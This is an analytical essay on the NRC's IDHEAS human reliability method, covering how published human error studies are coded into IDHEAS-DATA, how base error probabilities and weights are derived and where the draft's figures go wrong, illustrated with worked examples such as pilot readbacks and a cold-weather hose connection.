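Baweja and colleagues asked interviewees why their methods combined factors as they did. Most said that multiplication was a convention and had no strong mathematical justification. Some also liked that it tends to give higher, and so more cautious, estimates. A result above 1 did not trouble them much, because they took it as a sign that the task needed fixing. Several cared more about identifying what made a task hard than about the exact number.

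The developer of HEART had seen no sign that factors do more harm together than the sum of their separate effects, while the NARA developer had seen some data in which they did. Baweja and colleagues reviewed published experiments on combinations such as heat and noise. The results mostly suggested that the effects add, and very rarely that the combined effect exceeds the sum. But many of these studies covered only one or two factors, and few papers had addressed the general question of how effects combine. Baweja and colleagues concluded that the literature favors addition but does not settle the matter, and they suggested experiments that vary three factors at a time.

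It also left open the possibility that effects multiply, because nearly everyone interviewed believed that factors influence one another. This argument is weak. Cold weather makes people wear heavy gloves, for example, but an analyst cannot learn from this how to combine the effects of cold and gloves on errors. A statistical interaction does not always favor multiplication either. At each of the three middle levels of brightness, the higher acceleration roughly doubled the pilots' errors. Brightness and acceleration therefore interacted if their effects are added, but not if they are multiplied.

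Several of those interviewed singled out time, since a crew without enough of it will fail whatever the other conditions are. The laboratory also consulted experts on time as part of the same evaluation of IDHEAS for the NRC, but did not ask them whether to add or multiply effects. *Use of Expert Elicitation Guidance to Inform a Small-Scale Knowledge Judgment Application* (Coles, Baweja and Jefferson, 2024) describes a July 2022 workshop with six experts, and two more contributed by email. The laboratory asked them how to estimate the time an action requires and the time available for it. One expert observed that analysts need probability distributions only when the two times are close, because otherwise it is clear whether the crew will finish in time. The group also thought that estimates of the time available had more sources of uncertainty than the IDHEAS-ECA guidance covered, and called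 for a new study.

### Probabilities above 1

Adding the weights is less likely than multiplying them to produce probabilities above 1, but it can still do so. Baweja and colleagues took the three most severe weights for each of the five functions and varied the base HEPs to produce 3,671 scenarios per function. The calculated probability exceeded 1 in 86 percent of the scenarios for understanding, 80 percent for decisionmaking, 28 percent for action execution, 20 percent for detection and 2 percent for interteam coordination. The highest value was 48. These figures come from an appendix, and the main text gives a different range, from about 1 to nearly 50 percent. Because the team chose the most severe weights, neither set of figures indicates how often the problem would arise in practice.

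CREAM's guidance is to cut any such value to 1, so results of 1.1 and 48 look equally bad. Baweja and colleagues instead recommended passing the results through an S-shaped curve that keeps the scenarios in order of severity and leaves the base HEP unchanged when no weights apply.

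## How a published study becomes a data point

The base HEPs and weights in the IDHEAS formula have to come from measured error rates, but researchers rarely count errors in the categories that IDHEAS uses. An aviation study may report the number of garbled radio replies, and a maintenance record may list valves that nobody opened. The NRC staff therefore recode each published result by failure mode and PIF attribute, which they call generalization. The recoded results make up IDHEAS-DATA. In a later stage, called integration, the staff combine these results into base HEPs and weights.

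Xing and colleagues explain the coding in their draft report, which covers the data the staff had coded by 2019. They warn that nobody had independently verified the data points and advise analysts to check them before using them. The final version, the NRC's *The Integrated Human Event Analysis System*, came out in 2025, as did a verification of the database, *A Human Error Handbook and Verification of IDHEAS-DATA*.

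### Five kinds of source

An ideal source would report how often people attempted a task in one known context and how often they failed. It would include many repetitions and many people, and cover a range of tasks and circumstances. Xing and colleagues acknowledge that no such source exists, so they draw on five kinds of imperfect sources.

**Nuclear simulators and plant records** are closest to the intended use. The NRC collects results from operators' simulator training in a database called the Scenario Authoring, Characterization, and Debriefing Application (SACADA). SACADA uses the same model of cognition as IDHEAS, so its records need little conversion. In one scenario that Chang describes, 14 crews had to notice that a cooling pump had tripped, and one crew failed. The record classifies this as a detection task. It includes the details that the alarm panel was dark beforehand and that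 the crew had no procedure to prompt them, along with a comment that the crew missed a key alarm through "poor practices". Because there were only 14 runs, a record like this is better evidence of why a crew failed than of how often crews would fail.

Plant records can cover far more repetitions. Preischl and Hellmich studied maintenance at German nuclear plants and found one error in 490 operations of a circuit breaker, one in 33 connections of a test cable, and one in seven transports of fuel assemblies. However, they used events that the plants had to report, so the records may leave out errors that someone corrected in time. Chang reports that early comparisons of simulator data with other sources, such as maintenance data, show differences too large to ignore, and that the NRC has not yet identified the causes.

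**Operational records from other industries** also describe trained people doing real work, but they usually average over good and bad conditions. Xing and colleagues would use such an average only to check a range of HEPs obtained another way. A record is more useful if someone has sorted the errors by circumstance, as aviation researchers have done by length of radio message.

**Experiments** are the best source for weights, because a researcher can change one circumstance and hold the others steady. In one experiment, 169 college students who had to compare and confirm numbers while pairing Bluetooth devices took 35 seconds on average without distractions and 88 seconds with red images in view. When two circumstances change together, researchers can't separate their effects. A 1990 NRC report on control stations outside the control room estimated a human error probability of 0.02 in ideal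 conditions and 0.57 with both a poor interface and work spread over several places. These estimates give a combined weight of 28.5 but no weight for either problem alone.

**Expert judgment** can supply a typical value and a range for a situation nobody has measured, but experts often don't write down their assumptions. The panel that estimated probabilities for the at-power method assumed that control room operators with procedures and the right information would reach the correct diagnosis. A similar assumption had misled many teams in the Norwegian trial, and Xing and colleagues caution that it may also be wrong for work outside the control room.

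**Rankings of causes** come from accident investigations and usually lack a denominator. For example, Kyriakidis and colleagues found that safety culture accounted for 19 percent of the factors in British railway accidents caused by human error, familiarity for 15 percent, and distraction for 13 percent. An analyst can use such a list to decide which attributes to look for, but cannot turn it into an error rate. Suppose staff were distracted in 13 percent of accidents. If they are also distracted 13 percent of the time on ordinary days, distraction makes no difference, but if they are distracted only 1 percent of the time, it makes an accident about 15 times more likely.

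### The 27 tables

IDHEAS-DATA has one table for each of the 20 factors and seven more for other parts of the method.

| Tables | Contents | Use |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Error rates for scenario familiarity, information, and task complexity | Base HEPs |
| 4–20 | Error rates as an attribute of one of the other 17 factors varies | PIF weights |
| 21 | Error rates in near-ideal conditions | The lowest HEP for each failure mode |
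| 22 | Error rates with two or more attributes, separately and together | The interaction factor, C |
| 23–24 | How long tasks take and what makes them longer | P_t, the probability of running out of time |
| 25–26 | Cases in which one action affected another, or people recovered from an error | Judging dependency and recovery |
| 27 | Situations in which a high share of people failed | Recognizing the main causes of failure |

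*Quantifying and Reducing HRA Uncertainty in Advanced Reactors* (Radziszewski and Sakurahara, 2026) reports that the final version still has 27 tables. It also notes that the database has fewer entries for harsher conditions, so the estimates for the worst situations are based on the least data.

The table of near-ideal conditions has the strictest entry rules. An error rate should come from a large number of attempts at a single task with a single failure mode. None of the 20 factors should be making the task harder, the workers should have enough time and someone to check their work, and the count should include errors they later corrected. Xing and colleagues concede that hardly any source meets all these conditions. Their sample entries, from the German maintenance data, include one failure to operate a valve in 1,470 attempts and seven selections of the wrong control in 8,058.

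Two of those entries break the rule about harmful factors. The note beside the wrong-control errors mentions similar controls within reach, and another entry mentions badly placed indicator lamps. Both are problems of the human-system interface, so the true minimum may be lower. But errors that workers corrected may never have been reported, which would make the recorded rates too low. The rates in the table are slightly higher than the plain fractions. For example, one failure in 1,470 is 0.00068, but the entry gives 0.0008. The recorded values match the medians of the same kind of Bayesian estimate that the researchers used in the Norwegian trial.

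A sample entry in the table of completion times shows why the warning about unverified data was necessary. It lists the times at which four crews in the American trial stopped the reactor coolant pumps after losing cooling water, from 7.6 to 11.5 minutes. These are labeled as times since the reactor shut down, but they were measured from the start of the scenario, three minutes before the shutdown. The correct range is 4.6 to 8.5 minutes. An error of three minutes matters because an even smaller difference in a time estimate decided one human error probability in that trial.

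### Filling in a row

Each row in the first 20 tables is one data point. A single study can supply several, for instance if it measured two tasks or varied two attributes. The coder works in five steps:

1. Analyze the source: what people had to do, who they were, what counted as an error, and whether they had enough time.
2. List the mental activities the task required and match them to failure modes. If several apply and the source does not separate the errors, the row lists them all.
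3. Match the circumstance that the researchers varied to a PIF attribute, and note how they measured it.
4. Record any other attributes that were present, such as fatigue or the lack of a second person to check the work.
5. Record doubts about the source and about the coding.

The first 20 tables give each failure mode only as one of the five top-level functions. A coder may trace an error to a particular processor, but the row will show only the function's letter, such as "D" for detection or "E" for action execution.

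The fourth step matters because every extra difficulty adds to the error rate, most clearly a time limit. Suppose 20 percent of the people in a study failed, and 15 percent would have run out of time even without making a mistake. If the two causes are independent, the rate of cognitive error is 1 − 0.80/0.85, or about 6 percent. A coder who ignored the time limit would enter 20 percent, more than three times the correct rate.

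Xing and colleagues work through one example for a base HEP and one for a weight. The first is an aviation study, Prinzo, Hendrix and Hendrix (2006), in *The Outcome of ATC Message Complexity on Pilot Readback Performance*. The second is a 2017 laboratory experiment by Altmann and colleagues on interruptions. The seven columns of the draft's rows contain the following:

| Column | Pilot readback | Interruptions |
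|---|---|---|
| 1. Attribute | C11: number of key messages to keep in mind | MT2: interruption |
| 2. Failure mode | Understanding | Action execution |
| 3. Error rates | From 3.6% at 5 messages to over 50% above 20 | 2% with no interruption; 4%, 10% and 14% after 3, 13 and 22 seconds |
| 4. Task and error | Pilots repeat a controller's instructions; errors are wrong or missing items | People carry out a sequence of steps on a computer; errors are losses of place |
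| 5. Measure of the attribute | Key messages in one transmission | Length of the interruption in seconds |
| 6. Other factors and uncertainty | Mixture of normal and "emergent" operation | Left blank |
| 7. Reference | Prinzo and colleagues | Altmann and colleagues |

### Pilots repeating instructions

When an air traffic controller gives an instruction, the pilot repeats it so that the controller can catch any mistake. Prinzo and colleagues analyzed about 50 hours of these exchanges from five of the busiest approach and departure control centers in the United States. They paired 11,159 transmissions with the pilots' replies and found errors in 688 of the replies, or 6.2 percent.

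The draft reports their results twice, once in its text and once in the sample row, and the two versions disagree.

| Message complexity | Draft's text | Draft's row | Original study |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | About 4% | – | 2.28% |
| 5 | – | 3.6% | 3.63% |
| 8 | – | 5% | 5.00% |
| 11 | – | 11% | 10.84% |
| 12 | 30% | – | 12.06% |
| 15 | – | 23% | 22.64% |
| 17 | – | 32% | 32.32% |
| 20 or more | Over 50% (above 20) | Over 50% (above 20) | 50.00% |

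The row is right except for its last entry, but the text is wrong. The text's figure for a complexity of 12 is two and a half times too high. The row also makes the error rate appear to rise more smoothly than it did in the original study, where the rate was higher at a complexity of 3 (5.8 percent) than at 4 and hardly changed between 16 and 19. The 50 percent figure comes from fewer than 50 messages, whereas the rate at a complexity of 4 comes from 2,718.

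A more serious problem is that the row measures what the pilots had to remember in "key messages", while Prinzo and colleagues counted the words and numbers that carried new information. By their rules, "descend and maintain three thousand five hundred" has a complexity of 6, although it is one instruction. They also sorted transmissions by the number of topics, such as heading, altitude or speed, which is much closer to a count of messages. Pilots made errors in 3.8 percent of replies to transmissions with one topic, 6.1 percent with two, 8.5 percent with three, and 25.7 percent with four. For a worker who has to remember four separate instructions, the draft's row suggests an error rate of less than 4 percent, while the count by topics suggests about 26 percent.

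The error rate depends just as much on the scoring. If a controller said "turn left heading two one zero" and the pilot answered only "two one zero", Prinzo and colleagues counted an error because the reply didn't identify the number as a heading. About 64 percent of all errors were omissions. Under a more lenient standard that accepted partial numbers and some missing words, the overall error rate fell from 6.2 to 1.3 percent. Many of the pilots who shortened their replies may have understood the instruction.

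The sixth column leaves out an important circumstance. Xing and colleagues describe the flights as a mixture of normal and "emergent" operation without time constraints. Prinzo and colleagues describe normal, day-to-day operations, but they had asked for recordings from the busiest periods. Pilots approaching an airport made about three times as many errors per reply as those departing, and the number of topics made a clear difference only on approach. Pilots on approach must also complete checklists and set up the aircraft for landing. Part of the effect that the row assigns to complexity may therefore come from multitasking, which has its own table.

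### Why the readback errors count as failures of understanding

The draft's analysis first lists the task's mental activities as perceiving and communicating information. A few lines later it describes them as identifying, comprehending and relating the messages, so it codes the errors as failures of understanding.

The first description fits detection better. Detection's processors include perceiving information (D3) and retaining or communicating it (D5). Xing and Chang list "not retained" and "miscommunicated" information among the detailed failure modes of detection, and a pilot who forgets half an instruction or repeats it wrongly could fit either. In an NRC example, an operator has too many plant parameters to track, and detection fails because the operator's memory is overloaded.

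There is also a case for understanding, because an instruction to cross a certain point above one altitude and then descend to another makes sense only if the pilot relates its parts. But a readback is a weak test of comprehension, since a person can repeat a sentence without understanding it, or understand it and still leave out some of the words.

A second study also points toward memory or abbreviation. Prinzo, Hendrix and Hendrix (2009), in *The Outcome of ATC Message Length and Complexity on En Route Pilot Readback Performance*, examined 51 hours of radio traffic with aircraft cruising between airports. More complex messages led pilots to leave out more, but had no statistically significant effect on how often they replaced or transposed an item. A pilot who had misunderstood an instruction would be more likely to repeat something wrong. About 71 percent of replies were faulty in some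 way, nearly all because of omissions, so the error rate again depends heavily on whether omissions count as errors.

The coding rules allowed the row to list both detection and understanding. The NRC staff listed only understanding, so these rates are evidence for the base HEP of understanding but not of detection. A different coder could have followed the same five steps and listed the rates under detection instead.

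### People resuming an interrupted task

Altmann and colleagues trained people to carry out a sequence of steps on a computer from memory, then interrupted them for about 3 to 30 seconds at a time. As people resumed, the researchers counted sequence errors (losing one's place) and nonsequence errors (doing the right step incorrectly).

Dividing each rate of sequence errors by the rate without interruptions gives the weights:

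| Interruption | Sequence errors | Weight | Nonsequence errors | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 1 | 2% | 1 |
| 3 seconds | 4% | 2 | 2% | 1 |
| 13 seconds | 10% | 5 | 2% | 1 |
| 22 seconds | 14% | 7 | 2% | 1 |

An earlier experiment supports the figure for short interruptions. In *Momentary Interruptions Can Derail the Train of Thought*, Altmann, Trafton and Hambrick (2014) found that interruptions of 2.8 seconds doubled the rate of sequence errors and interruptions of 4.4 seconds tripled it. The rate of nonsequence errors again did not change.

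Coding these errors as failures of action execution is less controversial than the readback study's coding because the participants were carrying out steps they already knew. Xing and colleagues see no significant uncertainty in this data point because the experiment was well controlled. However, the controls apply to the measurements, and turning those measurements into a weight for a different task involves further choices.

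The weight depends partly on which errors are counted. Action execution covers both skipped steps and steps done badly. If the two never occur on the same step, the total error rate is 4 percent without an interruption and 16 percent after a 22-second interruption, which gives a weight of 4 instead of 7.

The weight also depends on how much of a task it covers. The researchers measured errors made when people resumed a task after an interruption, whereas IDHEAS applies a weight to the failure of a whole critical task. Suppose a task has 20 steps, with an independent 2 percent chance of losing one's place at each. The chance of at least one such error is 33 percent. If one 22-second interruption raises the chance at a single step to 14 percent, the total rises to 41 percent. The weight for the whole task is then about 1.25, and it would be 7 only if the task had a single step.

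The participants also worked alone, with nobody to check for mistakes. Xing and colleagues mention this in their analysis, although the sixth column of the sample row is blank. The lack of checking affected the interrupted and uninterrupted steps alike, so it would cancel out in the division if the effects of different factors multiplied, but IDHEAS adds them. Suppose that working without checks has a weight of 2. The uninterrupted rate is then twice the base HEP, and a 22-second interruption raises it to 14 times the base. Of that total, 1 is the base HEP, 1 comes from the lack of checking, and the remaining 12 come from the interruption, which therefore has a weight of 13.

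## From data points to base probabilities and weights

In 2019 the NRC staff combined the coded rows to get the numbers for IDHEAS-ECA, the working method. They needed a lowest HEP for each of the five failure modes, a base HEP for each failure mode under each attribute of the three base factors, and a weight for each failure mode under each attribute of the other 17 factors. The staff worked these out by hand, using averages, interpolation and engineering judgment. Statistical regression could in theory have fitted them all to the data at once, but Xing and colleagues thought that with so many unknowns and so few data points the results would be unstable and would depend on the starting values.

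They also had to decide how finely to grade each attribute. In the data on cold workplaces, for example, errors rise by a factor of 1.1 to 2 at habitable temperatures and by a factor of up to 3 to 5 in extreme cold, so two grades are enough. Some other attributes have a scale from 1 to 10, with descriptions at 1, 5 and 10.

### Which rows count most

The staff ranked the rows by origin. Data from nuclear plants and simulators came first, followed by records from other industries, experiments, expert judgment, and statistics with no specific context. Where good nuclear data existed, the staff based the estimate on them and used the other rows to adjust it. Otherwise they started from the mean of the available rows. The ranking is a judgment about relevance, and a highly ranked row can still be weak evidence.

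The SACADA simulator records provide uneven evidence for anchoring the probabilities. Operators performed unsatisfactorily in 13 of 1,718 diagnoses in standard scenarios (0.8 percent), 7 of 800 in novel ones (0.9 percent), and 8 of 69 in scenarios classed as anomalies (12 percent). For decisions, they did so in 24 of 4,691 in standard scenarios and 1 of 92 in anomalies, so the anomaly rate for decisions is based on a single failure. Any of these scenarios may also have involved other difficulties.

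### Separating mixed rates

A row with one failure mode and one attribute can go straight into an average. Most rows mix several. Xing and colleagues call separating them "detaching" and describe it as the most essential step in the process.

If an error rate covers two failure modes, the staff assume it splits equally between them unless the source suggests a different split. For example, the database lists an error rate of 6 percent for pilots with fewer than 500 flight hours under both understanding and decisionmaking, so each would get 3 percent.

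When a data point comes from people working under a time limit, the staff subtract the time limit's effect from the error rate. In an invented example, people under a time limit fail at 10 percent of familiar tasks and 25 percent of unfamiliar ones, and the lowest HEP is 0.1 percent. The staff would attribute 9.9 percentage points to the time limit and the remaining 15.1 to cognitive error in the unfamiliar task. IDHEAS treats the two as independent ways to fail, which would give 16.8 percent for the cognitive part, so the subtraction slightly understates it.

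Some rates cannot be separated at all. If two attributes were always present together, their combined weight only sets an upper limit on each.

The staff estimated the sizes of many corrections from the same database. To find the weight of one attribute, they had to remove the effects of others whose weights they were also estimating. They started with the rows that mixed the fewest attributes, used those estimates to correct the more mixed rows, then recalculated and repeated the process. Repetition can make the estimates consistent with one another, but an error in an early one can affect many later ones.

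Even a clean experiment can yield more than one weight for the same factor. In one experiment, 120 people solved geometric analogies, either relaxed or under time pressure. Pressure raised the error rate from 1.2 to 4.6 percent on simple problems, a weight of 3.8, and from 8.3 to 37.5 percent on complex ones, a weight of 4.5. For complex problems under pressure, multiplying the separate effects of pressure and complexity predicts an error rate of 32 percent, which is closer to the observed 37.5 percent than the 12 percent predicted by adding them. Unlike the driver data, this result supports the decision to let complexity set the base HEP and to multiply it by the weights of other factors.

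### Attributes without error rates

Nobody had measured error rates for many attributes, particularly those of work processes and of team and organization factors. The staff assigned a weight of 1.2 if studies had found that the attribute worsened some other measure of performance, and 1.1 if the evidence came only from ratings, observations or analyses of causes. Xing and colleagues intended these weights as placeholders until better data arrived. A weight of 1.1 raises a base HEP of 0.01 to only 0.011, so when such an attribute hardly changes the result, the reason may be a lack of data rather than evidence that the attribute is harmless.

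The earlier at-power method had similar difficulties. In *Challenges in leveraging existing human performance data*, a Sandia National Laboratories study, Liao, Groth and Adams tried to use existing data to estimate probabilities for the method's 14 crew failure modes, each of which had a decision tree covering different contexts. They worked through two examples and identified five major technical challenges, which they thought reflected general problems with human performance data as well as the needs of that method.

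### Twelve rows for detection

Xing and colleagues show the full procedure for one number, the lowest HEP for detection. They correct an error rate when its source does not meet the conditions for a lowest HEP. The table combines their general rules with the rules specific to this example.

| Condition | Correction if the source does not meet it |
|---|---|
| Many attempts | None, but the coder notes the doubt |
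| None of the 20 factors makes the task harder | Divide by 5 to 10 for complexity, and by the summed weights of any other attributes |
| No time limit | Subtract the estimated effect of the limit |
| Workers check their own work and others check it too | Divide by 5 if one kind of check is missing, or by 10 if both are |
| One failure mode of one task | Divide the rate among the failure modes |
| The count includes errors that people later corrected | Multiply by 2 to 10 |

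In one of the 12 rows, operators in simulator training failed to detect 4 of 1,872 alarms, a rate of 0.0021. Other, unspecified difficulties may have been present, so the staff divided by 5 to 10 and got a range of about 0.0002 to 0.0004. In another row, military operators misread meters at a rate of 0.0005. The operators had checked their own readings, but nobody else had checked them, so the staff divided by 5 and got 0.0001.

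The staff then averaged the ten corrected rows that they had not classed as expert judgment. They reported a mean of 0.00018 and an average lower bound of 0.00014. They chose 0.0001 as the lowest HEP because they considered the lower end of the data more appropriate than the mean.

The calculation contains several mistakes. One row gives 0.005 divided by 10 as 0.0002 instead of 0.0005. Another gives 0.0009 divided by 5 as 0.00048 instead of 0.00018. The overall mean also doesn't match the means reported for the three groups of sources, which imply an overall mean of about 0.00027. With the two rows corrected, the mean is about 0.0003, three times the chosen value.

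None of the measured rates was below 0.0005 before correction, but three rows give exactly 0.0001 after correction. One is the meter-reading rate divided by 5. The other two were engineering judgments from the start, and the staff had filed one of them under controlled experiments. The chosen value is therefore largely a judgment, although the calculation makes it look like a measurement.

The staff checked the result against expert judgments and error rates for whole events, such as pilot errors that caused accidents. People can fail in several ways during a whole event, so its error rate should be higher than the lowest HEP for one failure mode. Comparing the result with event rates can therefore reveal an estimate that is too high but not one that is too low, and an estimate of 0.00001 would also have passed.

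Two of the rates for whole events were lower than 0.0001. In the first, air traffic controllers made 800 recorded errors in 40 million operations, or 0.00002 per operation. The staff multiplied this by 5 to 10 to allow for errors that people had corrected, and reported a range of 0.0002 to 0.0004, well above their estimate. The correct range is 0.0001 to 0.0002, which leaves no margin at the lower end. The second was the rate of aviation accidents attributed to human error, 0.0000055 per flight. The staff treated it as a pilot error rate multiplied by a controller error rate, and calculated pilot error rates of 0.001 or more, also well above their estimate.

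For some other base HEPs and weights, the staff used the experts' 2018 estimates for FLEX equipment as benchmarks and adjusted their own figures within the ranges of uncertainty.

Xing and colleagues say they used a similar process to get the lowest HEPs of 0.0001 for action execution and 0.001 for each of understanding, decisionmaking and interteam coordination, but they do not show the steps. They had only a few data points for decisionmaking. The entries for interteam coordination include a rate of 0.002 speech errors per word, which has little to do with whether two teams share a plan.

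### Action execution and the German records

Much of the evidence for action execution comes from German nuclear plants. In *Human error probabilities from operational experience of German nuclear power plants*, Preischl and Hellmich (2013) set out to check and extend existing error databases, especially THERP's. They used plant event reports and, for suitable tasks, worked out how often workers had performed the task and how often they had failed. Preischl and Hellmich (2016) added 30 estimates in a second part with the same title. GRS, a German reactor safety research organization, reports more than 100 suitable samples from plant experience and describes the use of Bayes' method, which engineers also apply to failures of mechanical and electrical components.

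A Bayesian estimate starts with a prior, a distribution that describes how plausible each error rate is before one sees the data. The Jeffreys prior, a common choice when little is known in advance, is Beta(0.5, 0.5). After *k* errors in *n* attempts, the distribution becomes Beta(*k* + 0.5, *n* − *k* + 0.5). The true error rate is equally likely to be above or below this distribution's median. For one error in 1,347 attempts, the plain ratio is 0.00074, the median 0.00088 and the mean 0.0011.

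The five German values in the draft's worked example of lowest HEPs match the Jeffreys medians. In the table for scenario familiarity, however, the staff entered several of the same records as plain ratios, so the one error in 1,347 attempts appears there as 0.000742 instead of 0.000878. The difference is small compared with the uncertainty from so few errors, shown here with all rates per 10,000 attempts:

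| Errors | Attempts | Plain ratio | Jeffreys median | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,470 | 6.8 | 8.0 | 1.2–27 |
| 1 | 1,347 | 7.4 | 8.8 | 1.3–29 |
| 2 | 2,088 | 9.6 | 10.4 | 2.7–27 |
| 3 | 3,067 | 9.8 | 10.3 | 3.5–23 |
| 7 | 8,058 | 8.7 | 8.9 | 4.5–16 |

All five medians are close to 10 per 10,000, but the NRC's lowest HEP for action execution is 1 per 10,000, below every range in the table. The correction rules could bring the rate closer to that value. If workers had checked their own work but no colleague had, dividing the rate for the seven errors by 5 would give about 1.8 per 10,000. For a gauge-reading task in the detection example, the staff divided by 7 to allow for a missing check and a possible interface problem, and the same correction here would give 1.3 per 10,000. But if workers had fixed some errors before anyone reported them, the rate would have to be multiplied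 by 2 to 10, which could raise it to 89 per 10,000. The records do not show whether either condition applied. Two other entries for action execution, from offshore oil work, are 1 and 0.1 per 10,000, and both are engineering judgments.

The way the German records were collected is a better argument for a low value. Preischl and Hellmich started from reported events, so every task in these samples had failed at least once. Suppose that many tasks have a true error rate of 1 per 10,000 and that workers perform each of them 1,347 times. About one task in eight would fail at least once. It would usually enter the database with a median of 8.8 per 10,000, while the other seven would be missing. This selection would not explain the seven errors in 8,058 attempts, because a rate of 1 per 10,000 would produce fewer than one error on average. For that task, the similar controls within reach may have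 raised the rate.

This selection also affects the evidence on unfamiliar tasks. A task that workers have performed only seven times enters these samples only if they made at least one error, so its recorded error rate is at least one in seven. Recorded rates differ by up to three orders of magnitude between routine and extremely rare tasks, which Xing and colleagues take as evidence that unfamiliarity alone can raise an HEP from its lowest value to a very high one. Some of that difference would appear even if unfamiliarity had no effect. The SACADA records are better evidence because they include successful runs, and they still show a rate of unsatisfactory diagnoses about 15 times higher in anomalies than in standard scenarios.

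### Verification came after publication

Xing and colleagues published the integrated numbers in the IDHEAS-ECA manual almost three years before the NRC released its verification of the database. Comparing the database's rows with their sources can catch wrong entries, but it cannot show whether a missing check should count as a factor of 5 or whether a lowest HEP should come from the mean or the lower end of the data.

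The data also need updating as control rooms change. The NRC needed error data from fully digital control rooms to update the numbers in IDHEAS-ECA, so it asked Idaho National Laboratory to revisit earlier studies for such data.

### A Bayesian alternative

Radziszewski and Sakurahara had a similar concern about new reactors, where greater automation may create conditions for which there is little human performance data. They also noted that the uncertainty guidance in IDHEAS-ECA deals mostly with P_t, the probability of running out of time, and not with P_c, the probability of cognitive error. In July 2026, they proposed using Bayesian inference to estimate all the base HEPs and weights together. Their method is close to the joint fitting that the NRC staff had considered unstable, but where data are scarce, it gives a wide range of plausible values instead of one unreliable number.

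They tested the idea on a simplified model with two base factors and two weighted factors:

Y = [1 − (1 − θ₁)(1 − θ₂)] × [1 + (w₁ − 1) + (w₂ − 1)]

Here Y is the HEP, each θ is a base probability with three levels of severity, and each *w* is a weight with five levels. The data were 21 invented rows, such as two errors in 100 attempts with one base factor at its mildest level. Each base probability had a uniform prior from 0 to 1, except that more severe levels had to have higher probabilities. Each weight was fixed at 1 for the mildest level and had a uniform prior from 1 to 5 for the other levels.

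In Radziszewski and Sakurahara's three example calculations, the 95th percentile of the HEP was 1.9 to 3.6 times the 5th. The most uncertain example included a weight level with no rows. They warned that the ratio could reach 5 to 10 where a level had fewer than three rows, although it stayed below that range in all three examples.

Where a level has no rows, its range repeats the starting assumption. If a weight is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 5, its 95th percentile is four times its 5th. If the maximum is 50, the ratio is about 14. A maximum of 5 is too low for some of the NRC's own data, since the weight for a 22-second interruption was 7.

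Invented data can show whether the calculation runs properly and which missing rows would add most to the uncertainty, but not how uncertain real IDHEAS estimates are, because the invented rows have no coding mistakes, hidden time limits or differences between pilots and plant operators. The ratios also leave out disagreement between analysts, which changed HEPs by a factor of ten or more in the simulator trials. Radziszewski and Sakurahara call their figures preliminary and are now applying the method to the full IDHEAS-ECA model and the real database.

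## Calculating an error probability with IDHEAS-ECA

The base HEPs and weights fill 15 tables in an appendix to the IDHEAS-ECA manual. Before an analyst can look anything up, she has to turn a plant scenario into a list of failure modes and attributes. She also has to estimate whether the crew would have enough time. Xing and colleagues divide the work into eight steps:

1. Describe the scenario and its timeline, note the conditions that could make the work harder, and identify the human failure events.
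2. Define each event, including what counts as success, what prompts the crew to act and how long they have. Then identify the critical tasks.
3. Choose the failure modes that apply to each critical task.
4. Choose the attributes that apply to each failure mode.
5. Calculate P_c, the probability of failing through cognitive error given enough time.
6. Calculate P_t, the probability that the time required exceeds the time available.
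7. Combine the two into the HEP: P = 1 − (1 − P_c)(1 − P_t).
8. Examine the uncertainties and the dependence between successive actions, and document the results.

NRC software does the arithmetic, though a calculator is enough for most of it. The first four steps and the time estimates require most of the judgment.

### From attributes to P_c

The calculation starts with a single failure mode, such as failure of understanding. The three base factors give its base HEP:

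P_base = 1 − (1 − P_info)(1 − P_fam)(1 − P_comp)

The three probabilities on the right are the table values for information, scenario familiarity and task complexity. Together they give the chance that at least one of three independent causes leads to an error. Information applies only to understanding and decisionmaking, while familiarity applies to every failure mode except interteam coordination. If no base attribute applies, the analyst uses the failure mode's lowest HEP (0.0001 for detection and action execution, 0.001 for the rest).

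The weights of the other 17 factors then raise the base HEP:

P_mode = P_base × [1 + (w₁ − 1) + (w₂ − 1) + … + (wₙ − 1)] × C ÷ Re

The IDHEAS-ECA manual leaves out the interaction factor, C, which is equivalent to setting it to 1. The recovery factor, Re, accounts for the chance that the crew will notice the error and correct it in time. Its default is also 1, and a value of 2 halves the error probability.

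The last two formulas combine the failure modes of each critical task, and then the tasks:

P_task = 1 − (1 − P_D)(1 − P_U)(1 − P_DM)(1 − P_E)(1 − P_T)

P_c = 1 − (1 − P_task1)(1 − P_task2) … (1 − P_taskm)

The analyst leaves out any failure mode that does not apply. The method treats each remaining mode as occurring after the earlier functions have succeeded, so the probability for understanding applies to a crew that already has the right readings. Multiplying these conditional probabilities is correct even when the functions are not independent, as long as the table values are conditional. That is doubtful, because crews that misread a situation may be the same ones that would have decided badly. The crews that read it correctly would then be better than average at deciding, and the table's rate for decisionmaking failures would be too high for them.

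The formulas also give any critical task that uses all five functions a P_c of at least 0.0032, however good the conditions. In the American simulator trial, one team divided the work into two steps and another divided the same work into 14. If each step were a critical task of this kind, the combined minimum would be 0.0064 for the first team and 0.044 for the second.

### Connecting a hose in the cold

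Suppose a field crew has to connect hoses to a portable pump on a cold, dark night. They have trained for this but rarely do it, and they need several procedures. For failure of action execution, the manual's tables give these values:

| Circumstance | Type of value | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Trained for but infrequently performed | Base HEP | 0.001 |
| Several procedures needed | Base HEP | 0.005 |
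| Temperature below 5°C | Weight | 1.5 |
| Poor lighting | Weight | 2 |
| Heavy gloves | Weight | 1.5 |

The base HEP is 1 − 0.999 × 0.995, or 0.006. The weights multiply it by 1 + 0.5 + 1 + 0.5 = 3, so the probability of failing in this way is 0.018.

Changing one input at a time shows how much depends on the analyst's choices:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| None | 0.018 |
| Nobody checks the work, entered under staffing (weight 1.1) | 0.019 |
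| The crew's inexperience entered as "unfamiliar elements" (base 0.005 instead of 0.001) | 0.030 |
| Nobody checks the work, entered under work processes (weight 10) | 0.072 |
| Unfamiliar, rarely performed scenario (base 0.033) | 0.11 |
| Extreme cold during precise work (weight 20 instead of 1.5) | 0.13 |
| Extremely rare event with no plan for it (base 0.35) | 1.06 |

The missing check appears twice because the tables list it under both staffing and work processes. Chang acknowledges that the short descriptions make such attributes hard to tell apart. An analyst who picks the work-process entry gets an HEP nearly four times as high as one who picks the staffing entry. The two SPAR-H teams in the American trial disagreed in much the same way over the misleading flow reading.

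The last result is above 1, so it cannot be a probability. Xing and colleagues give the Fukushima accident as an example of an extremely rare event, the kind FLEX equipment is meant for. With a base HEP of 0.35 for action execution, weights that together triple the base give a value above 1. The weights for cold, darkness and gloves do that here, although none of them is unusually large.

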